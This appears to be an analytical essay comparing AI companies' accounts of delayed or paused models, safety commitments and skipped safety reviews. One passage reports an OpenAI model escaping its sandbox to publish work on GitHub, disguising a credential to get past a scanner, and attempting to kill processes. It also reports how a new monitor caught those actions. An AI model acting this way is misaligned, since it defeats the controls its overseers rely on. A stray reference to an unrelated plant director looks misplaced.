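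Brundage also has a stake in the answer. If GPT-2's release was an overreaction based on a mistaken theory, that reflects badly on work he helped lead. He left OpenAI in October 2024, and Fortune (2024) reported his complaint that the company had increasingly restricted what he could publish. The company also disbanded his team, according to Obsolete's *End of an Era*. He was recalling motives from six years earlier, and people tend to remember motives less accurately than events. His statement that OpenAI released the model in steps therefore deserves more trust than his "None of it", even before anyone checks the posts.

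OpenAI had reasons to prefer the new story. MIRI's essayist argues that the company often makes decisions its earlier statements would have condemned, so it needs to have changed its mind about something. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* says that learning from deployed products suits the company's commercial strategy. Both are plausible motives for giving a convenient account, but neither is evidence that the account is false or that its writer disbelieved it.

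OpenAI's private motives in 2019 could also have differed from what either side describes. Nolan recalls that some critics suspected a publicity stunt, since OpenAI gave selected news outlets access to a demonstration while telling everyone else the model was too risky to share. Readers can't rule this out from the public posts, because a company seeking publicity would have written much the same things.

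The February post has six other named authors, including Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, and any of them could say whether sudden AGI came up. Clark looked back on GPT-2 in a 2024 essay. According to a summary by the programmer Simon Willison, Clark had become wary of giving governments powers they would never return, but stood by the 2019 advice that they should monitor AI's progress and effects. This is some evidence of how Clark judged the policy five years later, but not of whether he or his colleagues had expected a sudden jump. Emails from January and February 2019 would be better evidence than any new recollection.

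### What GPT-2 teaches

OpenAI's lesson follows only if the caution was excessive and differed from the company's current approach.

The first condition is partly a matter of hindsight. In February 2019, OpenAI called GPT-2's samples "of unprecedented quality" and close to human writing, so its caution may not have looked excessive given the model's *apparent* power. "The concerns look silly now, but that's hindsight," thezvi writes. However, some people objected before anyone knew the outcome. In *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, the online magazine The Gradient asked the company to release the model. The teaching group fast.ai made a case for release in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), a blog post dated the day after the announcement, but declined to say whether OpenAI should have released the model. OpenAI's 2025 verdict therefore matches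 the view of some of its 2019 critics, who wrote without the benefit of hindsight.

The lack of reported misuse before November 2019 is weaker support than it seems, because until then the public had only the smaller versions of GPT-2. What happened after the full release is better evidence. thezvi judges that the full model's impact turned out to be "nothing", even though defenses were still weak and OpenAI's detector missed about one text in twenty. An immediate release in February would probably have gone fine too. That doesn't make waiting a bad decision, since nobody could have known this in February and a nine-month delay did fairly little harm.

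Brundage's case is stronger on the second condition. OpenAI's 2025 page, *How we think about safety and alignment*, contrasts the GPT-2 release with learning from systems in use, but in August 2019 the company wrote that it would watch how people used the third version of GPT-2 before deciding on the fourth. The page also says that iterative deployment gives society time to adapt. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes the GPT-2 release in nearly the same terms, as an attempt to allow time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt.

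"100% consistent" is still an overstatement. Under iterative deployment, OpenAI learns from one system how to build the next, but it had finished the largest GPT-2 model before it released the smallest, so it was learning whether to publish a model it already had. OpenAI also published GPT-2 for others to download. If people had misused the August version, OpenAI could have held back the November one, but it could not have recalled the copies already downloaded, whereas a company that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off.

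Whichever account of 2019 is right, a smooth experience with GPT-2 is weak evidence about how larger jumps between models would go. Each version of GPT-2 was two to three times as large as the one before and otherwise much the same. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a company releases models often, with minor changes each time. He doubted that OpenAI's future systems would differ so little from one another.

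Brundage's worry about the burden of proof is based more on the page's tone than on its stated policy. OpenAI also wrote there that "the best time to act is before risks fully materialize", and that it might limit some models to trusted users or release only tools developed by an AI, rather than the AI itself. In an earlier statement, *Planning for AGI and beyond*, the company had likewise said it would significantly change its plans if the dangers of deployment came to outweigh the benefits. On the rest of the page, OpenAI commits to continued caution, which someone who read only the passage on GPT-2 would think it had outgrown.

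### Comparing two versions of a page

All of this depends on having the right text, and the version of the 2025 page that thezvi quoted differs in several places from the one on OpenAI's site:

| Subject | As thezvi quoted it | On OpenAI's site |
|---|---|---|
| Caution | "a level of caution disproportionate to their apparent power" | "outsized caution relative to their apparent power" |
| The release | "we didn't release the model" | "we initially didn't release the model" |
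| Fifth principle | "Shared Responsibility" | "Community effort" |
| Effects on society | "social tensions, disparities and inequality" | "increasing social tensions and inequality" |

The differences are too many and too scattered to be copying errors, so thezvi almost certainly used a different version of the text. He may have copied the live page before OpenAI edited it or worked from a draft.

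Quotations and links in other documents help date the page's wording. Nolan's article of 7 March 2025 quotes "outsized caution", so that wording existed by then. The second version of OpenAI's safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework*, links to a section of the page labelled "community-effort", which shows that the new heading was in use when OpenAI prepared that document. Neither source shows what the page looked like when it was first published.

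Dated copies could settle that, and the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine saves web pages with the time of each capture. A researcher would search the earliest captures of OpenAI's page for "disproportionate" and "outsized". If an early capture has "disproportionate" and a later one has "outsized", OpenAI edited the live page between the two captures. If even the first capture has "outsized", thezvi may have seen a draft, or the page may have changed before that capture. In that case, he could say when and where he copied the text, ideally with a saved file.

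The same method can also confirm that text on a page has not changed. The fast.ai post quotes a full sentence from OpenAI's February 2019 announcement about releasing only a much smaller model, and the same sentence appears on OpenAI's site today. This verifies only that sentence. OpenAI put its May 2019 addition under a dated heading, which makes it easy to spot, though a hurried reader can still mistake the words "staged release" for part of the February text.

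If OpenAI did edit the 2025 page, adding "initially" made it more accurate. Without that word, "We didn't release the model" is false, because OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November 2019. An editor might have added the word in response to criticism or after noticing the mistake. The changes to the heading and the passage on inequality have nothing to do with GPT-2, which suggests ordinary copy-editing. In both wordings, OpenAI attributes its caution to a belief in sudden AGI, so Brundage's objection applies to both.

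## Accounts of delayed and paused models

OpenAI's decisions about GPT-2 left dated posts and four models that anyone could download. A company that holds a model back leaves outsiders much less to examine. They can see when the model came out, but to confirm a delay they also need to know when the company would otherwise have released it. That date exists only in the company's plans, if anyone wrote it down. Outsiders also have to establish that the model was ready and that the company waited for the reason it gives.

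### The first Claude

Amodei says that Anthropic had a chatbot it could have released before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, which made chatbots popular, on 30 November 2022. Anthropic's essay *Core views on AI safety* (8 March 2023) gives an early public account. The company wrote that it had trained the first version of its model Claude in spring 2022 and "decided to prioritize using it for safety research rather than public deployments". It said it had since begun to release Claude because the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed. Anthropic gave the delay as an example of its care not to speed up AI progress.

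That essay is a retrospective account, since Anthropic published it almost a year after training the model and three months after ChatGPT's success. The company doesn't appear to have explained the decision publicly in 2022.

Amodei has told the story several times since. In CFR's *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, apparently from early 2025, the interviewer said a cynic would call the company's mission marketing, and asked for examples. Amodei answered that Anthropic had delayed Claude by "roughly six months" because it was unsure of the model's safety properties and of whether it wanted to start a race. He thought the delay had "real commercial consequences" but set the company's culture. On a podcast a year later, he said the company had feared an "arms race" that would leave too little time to build the systems safely, according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic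 had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026). He now called the decision "very commercially expensive" and said it had lost Anthropic the lead in consumer AI, but that "probably the world gained a few months".

Anthropic had already written in 2023 that it didn't want to advance the rate of AI progress, so it didn't invent the worry about a race later. Releasing Claude only once others had nearly caught up fits that aim. Anthropic didn't mention doubts about this particular model's safety in the 2023 passage, though a company with such doubts might well have used the model for safety research first.

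That passage also omits the commercial cost, which is the part hindsight is most likely to distort. Chatbots turned out to be worth a great deal, but in 2022 Anthropic's leaders knowingly gave up only what they then expected Claude to earn. If they expected a modest business, the decision wasn't much of a sacrifice when they made it, even though it turned out to be expensive.

The claim that the delay gained "a few months" is about right, provided that Claude would have set off the same race that ChatGPT did. Claude became publicly available in mid-March 2023, so a six-month delay implies it could have launched in mid-September 2022, 11 weeks before ChatGPT. If Anthropic could have launched it as early as June, the gap is six months. But Anthropic was a little-known start-up, so Claude might not have set off that race. And if people at OpenAI had heard how good the unreleased Claude was,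 that may have hurried them anyway.

Anthropic may also have been unready to release Claude. According to an automated Summify summary of an interview with Tom Brown, one of the company's founders, Anthropic held Claude back because it was uncertain about the model's effect on society and because its serving infrastructure, the computers and software needed to run a model for many users at once, was underdeveloped. The summary is only a lead until someone checks it against the recording. If Brown did say this, his account is less flattering to the company than the chief executive's but doesn't contradict it.

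Outsiders can confirm that Anthropic had a working chat assistant, because its researchers published a paper in April 2022 on training one. Launch plans, server contracts and revenue forecasts from that summer would show how close the company was to a release and what it thought it was giving up.

### Whether Anthropic promised to stay behind the frontier

Some critics say Anthropic's restraint in 2022 was part of a policy it later abandoned. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a discussion page on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes a summary of their charge that Anthropic's leaders repeatedly gave early investors, staff and others the impression that the company would not push the frontier of AI capabilities and would release only "second-best" models. According to the summary, Anthropic then released Claude 3 Opus and later models, which it described as advancing the frontier,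 without clearly acknowledging a change.

The 2023 essay contains no such promise. In it, Anthropic wrote that it must make every effort to stop safety research from accelerating dangerous technologies, but also that too much caution could leave safety-minded researchers working on systems far behind the frontier. The essay's account of Claude's release fits a second-best policy, and a reader could have expected the pattern to continue, but the account only described what Anthropic had done the year before.

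However, the charge concerns private conversations, and a leader can create a firm expectation without writing anything down. People who followed the company closely have disagreed online about how widely its staff described such a policy in 2022. Many of their recollections date from after the release of Claude 3 in 2024, when people had begun making the accusation. An investor presentation from 2021 or 2022, or notes made straight after a meeting, would be better evidence than more recollections.

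### Google and LaMDA

Google had an advanced chatbot before Anthropic existed. In January 2020 it described the chatbot, Meena, but said it was not releasing a public demonstration because of unsolved problems with safety and bias. It announced a successor, LaMDA, in May 2021. In a January 2022 paper, Google reported that extra training had made LaMDA's answers safer and more factual, though still worse than people's on both measures. From August 2022, members of the public could sign up to try a few restricted demonstrations, so the usual statement that Google "didn't release" LaMDA before ChatGPT is not quite accurate.

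These statements are stronger evidence than Anthropic's 2023 essay. Google made them before ChatGPT came out, so it can't have been trying to explain why a smaller company had released a chatbot first.

Google's emphasis changed afterwards. CNBC reported that at a staff meeting in December 2022, Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, said the company had to move more cautiously than a start-up because it had more reputation to lose. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said in 2025 that the chatbot had not yet reached a standard people would have accepted from Google. Safety, reputation and quality overlap, because a chatbot that invents medical advice is dangerous, embarrassing and a bad product. An executive could sincerely give any of the three as the reason for delaying it.

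Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, who had worked on Google's chatbots, left in 2021 to found a rival company, Character.AI. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in March 2023 that they had pressed Google to give more people access, and that executives refused because the system did not meet the company's standards for safety and fairness. Shazeer has blamed such caution on large companies' fear of harming their brands. As founders of a chatbot company, he and De Freitas had an interest in making Google look timid. But they largely agree with Google about what happened and what reason executives gave, and disagree only about whether the reason was a good one.

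Another departed employee, the engineer Blake Lemoine, supports the safety explanation. Google fired him in July 2022 after he publicly claimed that LaMDA was sentient. In 2023 he said that the company had been close to releasing a chatbot the previous autumn and had held back partly because of concerns he had raised. His account makes him look good, so it needs confirmation from someone else.

Google's next decision is harder to reconcile with a fixed safety standard. In March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT's launch, Google released Bard, a chatbot that ran on a smaller version of LaMDA. Google may have fixed the main problems in those months, or it may have accepted more risk once a rival had taken the lead. ChatGPT had also changed what the public expected, so a chatbot that made things up would have embarrassed Google less in March than in November. The launch reviews for LaMDA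 and Bard would help distinguish between these explanations, especially if each review included test scores and the score required for release.

If executives refused LaMDA because of its test scores, as Google says, the episode supports Google's case that a company can hold its own products to voluntary principles. But if they lowered the required score when a competitor appeared, it is also a reason to want rules that a company can't relax on its own.

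### How Anthropic describes its old promise to pause

In its 2023 essay, Anthropic also said it planned to commit publicly to developing models beyond a certain level of capability only if they met safety standards. It published these commitments that September as its Responsible Scaling Policy. PC Gamer quotes the original commitment as saying that the system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if Anthropic's safety procedures fall behind. GovAI also says Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place in time.

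Anthropic replaced that commitment in February 2026, in the third version of its policy. The introduction to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says the previous policy committed the company to making its own models acceptably safe, "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". In a post published the same day, Anthropic wrote that under the original policy it "should introduce a new and stricter set of safeguards" once a model passed certain levels. Both descriptions are accurate, but they leave out the part Anthropic was removing, which was what it had promised to do if the safeguards weren't ready.

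The stronger wording still appears at the back of the same policy document, in a changelog entry for the 2024 version, where Anthropic refers to its "commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards".

Anthropic acknowledged the change. Firstpost reports that the company confirmed it would "no longer abide by its commitment to pause", and the policy's new introduction includes an argument against one developer pausing alone. The softer description matters mainly for later readers. Someone who reads only the introduction in 2030 could conclude that Anthropic had once promised to build certain safeguards, and miss that it had promised to pause if it couldn't build them.

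Anthropic's description also makes the old policy sound more rigid in one respect than it was. In the 2024 version, Anthropic reserved the right to lower its required safeguards if a rival reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protections, so the policy did not apply entirely "without regard" to other developers. This exception weakens the argument that Anthropic had to rewrite the policy to allow for less careful rivals.

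In the post, Anthropic gave three reasons for the change: the evidence about whether models were dangerous was ambiguous, the political climate had turned against regulation, and one company would struggle to meet the highest requirements alone. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which called the strictest standard for protecting a model from theft "currently not possible". According to Semafor, an executive told TIME more bluntly that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The two explanations are compatible, because a requirement that takes years to meet matters much less to a company if its rivals are also waiting.

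Anthropic concludes that the whole industry needs rules, because if a careful company pauses alone, the least careful ones set the pace. But Anthropic also wrote that this situation "has not yet arisen" under its old promise, so its conclusion, which could be correct, is a prediction. The policy's first two and a half years provide no evidence about how such a pause would have worked out.

Part of the promise also remains. Anthropic says it will delay developing a model powerful enough to compress two years of recent AI progress into one year under either of two conditions. The first is that it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then delay until it can make a strong case that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is that it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can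 make such a case and it can't match them. Anthropic acknowledges that a company will rarely have such good evidence about all its rivals.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its word. Anthropic replies that it always planned the policy as a "living document", and its 2023 announcement did call the commitments an early version that would need revising. Readers could expect changes, but they had not been told that the commitment to pause might itself be dropped, and people who joined or praised the company because of that commitment had some reason to feel misled.

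An outsider can check most of this, because Anthropic lists earlier versions of the policy on its website. For several updates it provides a "redline", a copy with the changes marked. It lists none for version 3.0, the most extensive rewrite, though a redline of a text rewritten from scratch might not be much use. An outsider can't tell from the texts whether a model in training at the time was about to trigger the old pause. Capability test results from the preceding months would show this, as would the papers sent to Anthropic's board, which approves changes to the policy.

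### OpenAI's pause of a long-running model

On 20 July 2026, OpenAI reported that it had paused its staff's access to the new model that had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. The model could work alone for very long periods, and it sometimes used that persistence to get around restrictions. In one test OpenAI describes, the model was told to find faster ways of training a small language model and to post the results only on the company's internal Slack. After an hour of searching, it found a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and submitted its work to a public GitHub page.

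In another case, a scanner blocked the model from using a login credential. The model split the credential into two disguised pieces and later put them back together, and wrote openly that it was doing so to get past the scanner.

People outside OpenAI have evidence of what led to the pause, which is unusual for a claim of restraint. OpenAI closed the GitHub submission quickly, but participants in the public contest had already seen it. According to OpenAI, six later record-setting entries credit the method, including one by a model from Anthropic. OpenAI doesn't control the dates on those entries, which confirm the escape but not the pause.

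OpenAI gave no start date for the pause and didn't say how long it lasted or how many incidents came before it. It wrote that it had begun restoring access "several weeks" before the post. If the GitHub submission was one of the incidents that prompted the pause, as the post implies, its date sets an upper limit on how long the pause lasted. Access logs would give the exact length.

The evidence for the new safeguards is also thin. OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier tasks in which the model had misbehaved, and found that its new monitoring system caught "considerably more" of the bad actions. OpenAI gave no percentages and warned that the model might not repeat the same behaviour in a replay. It rated every action the system missed as low severity, but another reviewer might have rated one of them differently. That action was a command that would have ended every process the model had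 permission to end on its machine, and it failed only because it timed out.

OpenAI concluded that the experience "reinforced the value of iterative deployment", because limited use had exposed failures that its safety tests had missed. "Reinforced" is a fair word, since the company had held this view for years. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reported that releasing models had taught the company far more about safety than research alone could have. For example, it had prepared for political disinformation and then found customers using GPT-3 for spam about dubious medical products. The paper's first named author was Miles Brundage, who now disputes OpenAI's history of GPT-2.

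The 2026 episode supports the lesson less well than the company suggests. The GitHub incident happened "during an internal evaluation", so OpenAI learned about the model's most striking behaviour from a test, although not a safety test. A sceptic could conclude that the company should have run longer tests in a stronger sandbox before giving staff access. OpenAI partly agrees, since it has built tests from these incidents, but it presents the episode as a success for gradual deployment, although the facts also fit a failure of preparation.

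Probably no mild outcome would have counted against iterative deployment. Gradual release got credit for catching the model's misbehavior, but it would also have looked safe if the model had behaved well. A better test would be how many of the failures OpenAI could have found before release, and how much effort that would have taken. In 2022, OpenAI listed detailed retrospective reviews of safety incidents among its regular practices, so the document to request is its review of this case, if it carried one out.

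### Anthropic's six-week training delay

The most recent claim is the hardest to check so far. Amodei wrote in November 2026 that Anthropic had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security for its next generation of models than it then had. In the passage StanislavKrym reproduces, he added that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company acted "proactively". *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to projects such as alignment.

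The staff moves make the account more believable, because a company that was only waiting for chips would have less reason to reassign its engineers. The moves should also be easier to confirm than the delay, since more than 100 people know whether their jobs changed.

Amodei said these steps demonstrated Anthropic's belief in five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators inside companies, limits on AI systems improving themselves, and control over the pace of development. A legislator could cite the delay as evidence that a leading company can slow down and survive, but not yet as evidence that slowing down makes anyone safer. The forecasters at the AI Futures Project think the direct effect is small, and put the median postponement of dangerous capabilities at two to three days.

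A delay of 42 days can shrink that much quite easily. In an invented example, which is not the forecasters' own method, Anthropic has a 30% chance of being the first company to reach a dangerous capability, and it later makes up three-quarters of any time it loses. The average postponement is then

$$42 \times 0.25 \times 0.30 \approx 3 \text{ days}$$

Most of the reduction comes from assumptions about catching up and about rivals, so a rule that delayed every company and stopped them from catching up would achieve far more per week of delay. That supports Amodei's case for legislation, though it makes Anthropic's own gesture look small. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-wrote its 2022 post, made a related point about an earlier slowdown at Anthropic, telling Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing", not just "ad hoc decisions to slow down".

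The delay is also in tension with Anthropic's argument nine months earlier that a company pausing alone could make the world less safe. The two can be reconciled, since a six-week delay sets a company back much less than an open-ended pause. But Anthropic now has a text of its own to cite whether it wants to argue that acting alone works or that it doesn't.

Amodei makes the broader claim that Anthropic's track record validates its strategy. Assessing that claim depends more on which examples are chosen than on the details of any one of them. In October 2026 the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin listed nine actions in which he thought Anthropic had fallen short, including the change to its scaling policy. Amodei replied with a list of safety measures that had cost the company money. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports that Amodei conceded three of Calvin's nine points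 "could have been handled better", called four ordinary business, and defended the changes to the policy as necessary for flexibility. Mowshowitz agrees that the measures on Amodei's list were costly, but thinks that in several cases other considerations forced the company to take them.

Each man chose his own examples, so neither list shows how often Anthropic puts safety first. Measuring that would require a list of every occasion on which safety and profit conflicted, including those where the company chose profit and nobody outside heard about it.

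### Five claims compared

| Case | Company's early account | Later account | Argument it supports | What outsiders can confirm | Records that would help settle the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, 2022 | Safety research came first; release once the gap had narrowed (2023) | Fear of an arms race; high commercial cost (2025–2026) | Anthropic will give up profit for safety | A chat assistant existed by April 2022 | Launch plans, server contracts and revenue forecasts from 2022 |
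| LaMDA, 2021–2022 | Unsolved problems with safety and accuracy | Risk to reputation; quality too low | Voluntary principles work | Published test results; Bard's launch in March 2023 | Launch reviews for LaMDA and Bard |
| Anthropic's scaling policy | Pause training if safeguards fall behind (2023) | A commitment to put safeguards in place (2026) | Rules should bind the whole industry | The wording of each version | Capability tests and board papers from before the change |
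| OpenAI's pause, 2026 | Model evaded restrictions, so staff lost access for a time | None yet | Iterative deployment | The GitHub submission and entries that credit it | Access logs and the incident review |
| Anthropic's training delay, 2026 | Time to improve security and alignment | None yet | Laws on the pace of AI | The date and wording of the announcement | The earlier training schedule; records of chip use |

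### Cost, readiness, competition and security

Companies usually have several reasons for a delay, and an account that names only safety can still be sincere. But mixed motives affect how much of the delay a company can credit to restraint, which depends on when the model would have been ready if nobody had worried about safety. If Anthropic could not have served large numbers of users before January 2023, for example, restraint explains only the last two and a half months of the wait for Claude, and none of the time before ChatGPT. Even if Anthropic's leaders were honest about their fear of a race, the claim that this fear kept them from releasing Claude widely before ChatGPT would then be wrong.

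The same reasoning applies to the training delay. If the chips for the new model were going to arrive in mid-December anyway, waiting until January delayed training by a few weeks at most. There is no public evidence that the chips were due then, and the staff moves are some evidence against it. Checking the earlier training schedule would quickly settle the question.

Google also had plausible financial reasons to delay releasing a chatbot. John Hennessy, the chairman of its parent company, told Reuters in February 2023 that an exchange with a chatbot probably cost about ten times as much as an ordinary search. Google also earned most of its money from advertisements beside search results, which a chatbot might have displaced. These facts suggest that executives who heard the safety concerns had little financial reason to argue with them, at least until a competitor appeared, but they don't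 show that the concerns were false.

Competition gave Anthropic a reason to release Claude in 2022, so holding it back is some evidence of restraint. Competition also gave the company a reason to drop its promise in 2026, as one of its executives openly said. Its role in the training delay is less clear. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei first called for a slowdown in September 2026. A leading company benefits from rules that slow everyone down, which is a good reason to examine the proposed laws closely. That benefit explains the delay less well, because a company that slows down alone gives up part of its lead. It might still accept a six-week delay to look trustworthy to investors and lawmakers.

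Security is the hardest motive to separate from safety because the same work often serves both. Better protection for Anthropic's model weights, the files that contain a trained model, would keep them from both terrorists and competitors. OpenAI likewise needed its model to obey restrictions before it could sell anything similar. An engineer in 2026 might have seen little reason to ask which purpose mattered more, since both required the same tasks.

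## What leaked documents and sworn testimony showed about OpenAI's safety reviews

Most of the records that would show whether the companies' accounts of delayed models are accurate are still private. In spring 2026, a magazine investigation and a lawsuit made some of OpenAI's records public. They concern a test of GPT-4 that went ahead without a safety review, what Altman told colleagues about other reviews, and a promise of computing power for safety research.

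### The investigation and the trial

For "Sam Altman May Control Our Future—Can He Be Trusted?", published in the *New Yorker* in April 2026, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz interviewed more than 100 people and drew on two collections of documents. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder and then its chief scientist, compiled the first for some of the company's directors in 2023, before the board dismissed Altman that November and reinstated him within a week. Dario Amodei wrote the second, notes about his dealings with Altman at OpenAI, which he left in 2020 to found Anthropic.

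Farrow and Marantz wrote that neither collection "contains a smoking gun", in a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16*. Instead, the collections described many alleged deceptions that might each look minor alone. Mowshowitz, who often criticises Altman, found the article mostly fair but thought it belonged to the "make it look suspicious" school of journalism.

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million, filed the lawsuit in 2024 against the company, Altman and its president, Greg Brockman. He claimed that they had abandoned OpenAI's charitable mission in order to enrich themselves. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in late April 2026. By then, thousands of pages of evidence were already public, including parts of the main participants' depositions (sworn interviews with lawyers before a trial), according to a Verge column that TechYes (2026) reproduces.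 In *Pretrial Order No 1 in Musk v. Altman* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ordered the lawyers to publish admitted exhibits by 3 p.m. each day. From 4 May anyone could listen to the trial live, according to the court's notice *Musk v. Altman trial* (2026).

Transcripts and exhibits are worth checking because news reports of the same events differ. Madhyamam, an Indian news outlet, dates one of Microsoft's admissions to after the *New Yorker* article, but two members of Congress had written about that admission in August 2024. Mowshowitz describes Sutskever's material as seventy pages about Altman and Brockman, while a lawyer in the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* calls it a 52-page memo. Both could be right, since Sutskever testified that he wrote a separate memo about Brockman.

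### The test of GPT-4 in India

Microsoft launched a chatbot in its Bing search engine in February 2023, and a *New York Times* journalist soon described disturbing conversations with it. Futurism reported that people testing the chatbot had complained of similar problems on Microsoft's forum in late November 2022. In a statement published by Semafor, Microsoft said it had begun testing "a chat feature based on earlier models in India in late 2020" and had learned from it. In an April guide to the new Bing, Microsoft (2023) named GPT-4 among the technologies behind it.

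In October 2023, shortly before an international summit on AI safety in Britain, Microsoft sent the UK government a paper on its safety practices. The paper described the Deployment Safety Board, a joint body with OpenAI that reviewed powerful models "in advance of their first release or downstream deployment". The two companies had set up the board's processes in 2021, "well ahead of regulation", and Microsoft wrote that they had applied them to several models, including GPT-4.

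The *New York Times* reported on 4 June 2024 a former OpenAI employee's allegation that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in Bing in India in 2022 without the board's approval. Microsoft denied it at the time, as Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* reported that week. According to Madhyamam, Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw told the *Times* that the tests didn't involve GPT-4.

Microsoft then changed its account. In a letter to Altman dated 8 August 2024, Senator Warren and Representative Trahan (2024) wrote that the company had denied the testing "before reversing course". The reversal therefore came within about nine weeks of the article. The letter cites the *Times* for the whole episode, so it helps date the admission but isn't separate evidence that the test took place.

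Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, testified under oath about the test in May 2026. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, she said Microsoft had deployed a version of GPT-4 through Bing in India before the board had evaluated it. She didn't think the model posed a huge risk, but she thought the company should "set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful".

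OpenAI's lawyers got Campbell to agree that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI approached safety better than xAI, the AI company Musk founded. That may well be true, but it is irrelevant to whether the India test skipped the review.

Microsoft's statements can now be compared with its own admission:

| Date | Microsoft's statement | Compared with the admission |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Testing in India began in late 2020 with "earlier models" | May be true of 2020, but leaves out GPT-4 in 2022 |
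| October 2023 | The board's review process had been used on GPT-4 | May be true of the later launch, but leaves out the earlier test |
| June 2024 | The tests in India did not use GPT-4 | False |
| By August 2024 | An early version of GPT-4 was used before safety approval | Campbell's testimony agrees |

Like the Villaroche plant director's statement to Snecma's staff about the company's engines, the first two statements can be literally accurate and still give readers the wrong idea. A British official who read the October paper would have learned that a safety board reviewed models, including GPT-4, before their first release, but would have had no reason to suspect that GPT-4 had reached people in India before the board's review.

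The June 2024 denial was false, though it isn't clear whether anyone at Microsoft knew that at the time. Shaw may have relied on colleagues who remembered the earlier models and had forgotten the later one. Lying would also have been risky, because former OpenAI employees were already talking to reporters. The messages Shaw exchanged with the Bing team before he answered the *Times* would be the best evidence.

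Farrow and Marantz report that after a board meeting, an employee took Tasha McCauley, an OpenAI director, aside and asked if she knew about "the breach" in India. Altman had briefed the board for many hours without mentioning it. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, told the reporters that it was "kind of completely ignored". OpenAI's lead counsel rejected allegations about the episode, according to Windows Central.

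McCauley testified on the same day as Campbell. Piedmont Exedra, a local news site, reports that both suggested OpenAI was not properly fulfilling its mission. TechCrunch counts the India test among the warning signs that led to Altman's dismissal.

Altman may have said nothing because he didn't know. Madhyamam reports that Microsoft went ahead without telling OpenAI's leaders, but also that OpenAI had advised against the test. Both could be true if the advice came from more junior staff who didn't tell the leaders. If Altman did know, the omission was serious, because the directors were responsible for overseeing him and a skipped safety review was plainly relevant to that job. An email about the test that reached Altman before the meeting would settle much of this, as would a draft agenda with the item crossed out.

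Nobody now seems to dispute that the test took place without the board's approval. Warren and Trahan asked OpenAI to list every time its products had bypassed safety procedures. They also asked what level of capability triggered a review by the board, whose processes the two companies had set up about three years earlier. Without knowing that level, people can't tell whether a review was skipped or was never required.

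### Approvals for GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo

Farrow and Marantz also report that Altman assured OpenAI's directors that a safety panel had approved features planned for GPT-4. Helen Toner, another director, asked for the paperwork, which showed that the panel had not approved some of the features.

If the paperwork was complete, it is strong evidence that Altman's assurance was wrong, but much weaker evidence that he knew it was. A colleague might have told him that the approvals were done, or he might have thought that approval of the model covered everything built on it. The directors' memories of his exact words also matter. "The panel has approved these" means something different from "the panel is fine with these", and after a few months few people could say for certain which they had heard. Minutes that recorded the wording would help, as would any message in which a colleague had told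 Altman that approvals were still pending.

Toner's deposition, which lawyers played at the trial, makes it harder to say whether an approval was missing. She testified that the safety board's methods had become "somewhat less slapdash" over time, according to Lopatto (2026), who reported from the courtroom for The Verge. If the early reviews were slapdash, people may have disagreed in good faith about what counted as approval, and approved features may not have had much scrutiny. Toner had voted to dismiss Altman, so her concession that the methods improved deserves more weight than her complaint that they had been poor.

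Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, testified about a different conversation, in which Altman told her the legal department had decided a new model didn't need to go through the Deployment Safety Board. When a lawyer asked whether he was telling the truth, she answered "No". Futurism's *Under Oath* notes that she testified under threat of perjury. The Verge's report, which TechYes reproduces, adds that she had checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined the company as its general counsel.

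This appears to be the episode that Sutskever described in his memo under the heading "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB". Questioned by OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, in his deposition, he said that all the screenshots in that section had come from Murati, that he had not spoken to Kwon, and that he didn't know whether the model, GPT-4 Turbo, had gone through the DSB in the end. When Eddy asked whether Altman had supported or opposed a review, Sutskever testified, "In hindsight, I realize that I didn't know it," though he said he had thought he did at the time.

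Sutskever had come to see that his knowledge was second-hand, and he told Eddy that such knowledge was "an invitation for further investigation". He had not learned new facts that changed his view of what happened.

The memo and Murati's testimony therefore count as one source on what Altman said about the legal advice. Her testimony is the better version because she was in the conversation and lawyers could question her about it. Kwon is the obvious second witness. He might have told Altman that the rules didn't strictly require a review, and told Murati that holding one would be wise. In that case, Altman would have exaggerated or misunderstood the advice, and Murati would have been sincere in calling his statement untrue. A message Kwon wrote that week would distinguish this possibility from a plain falsehood.

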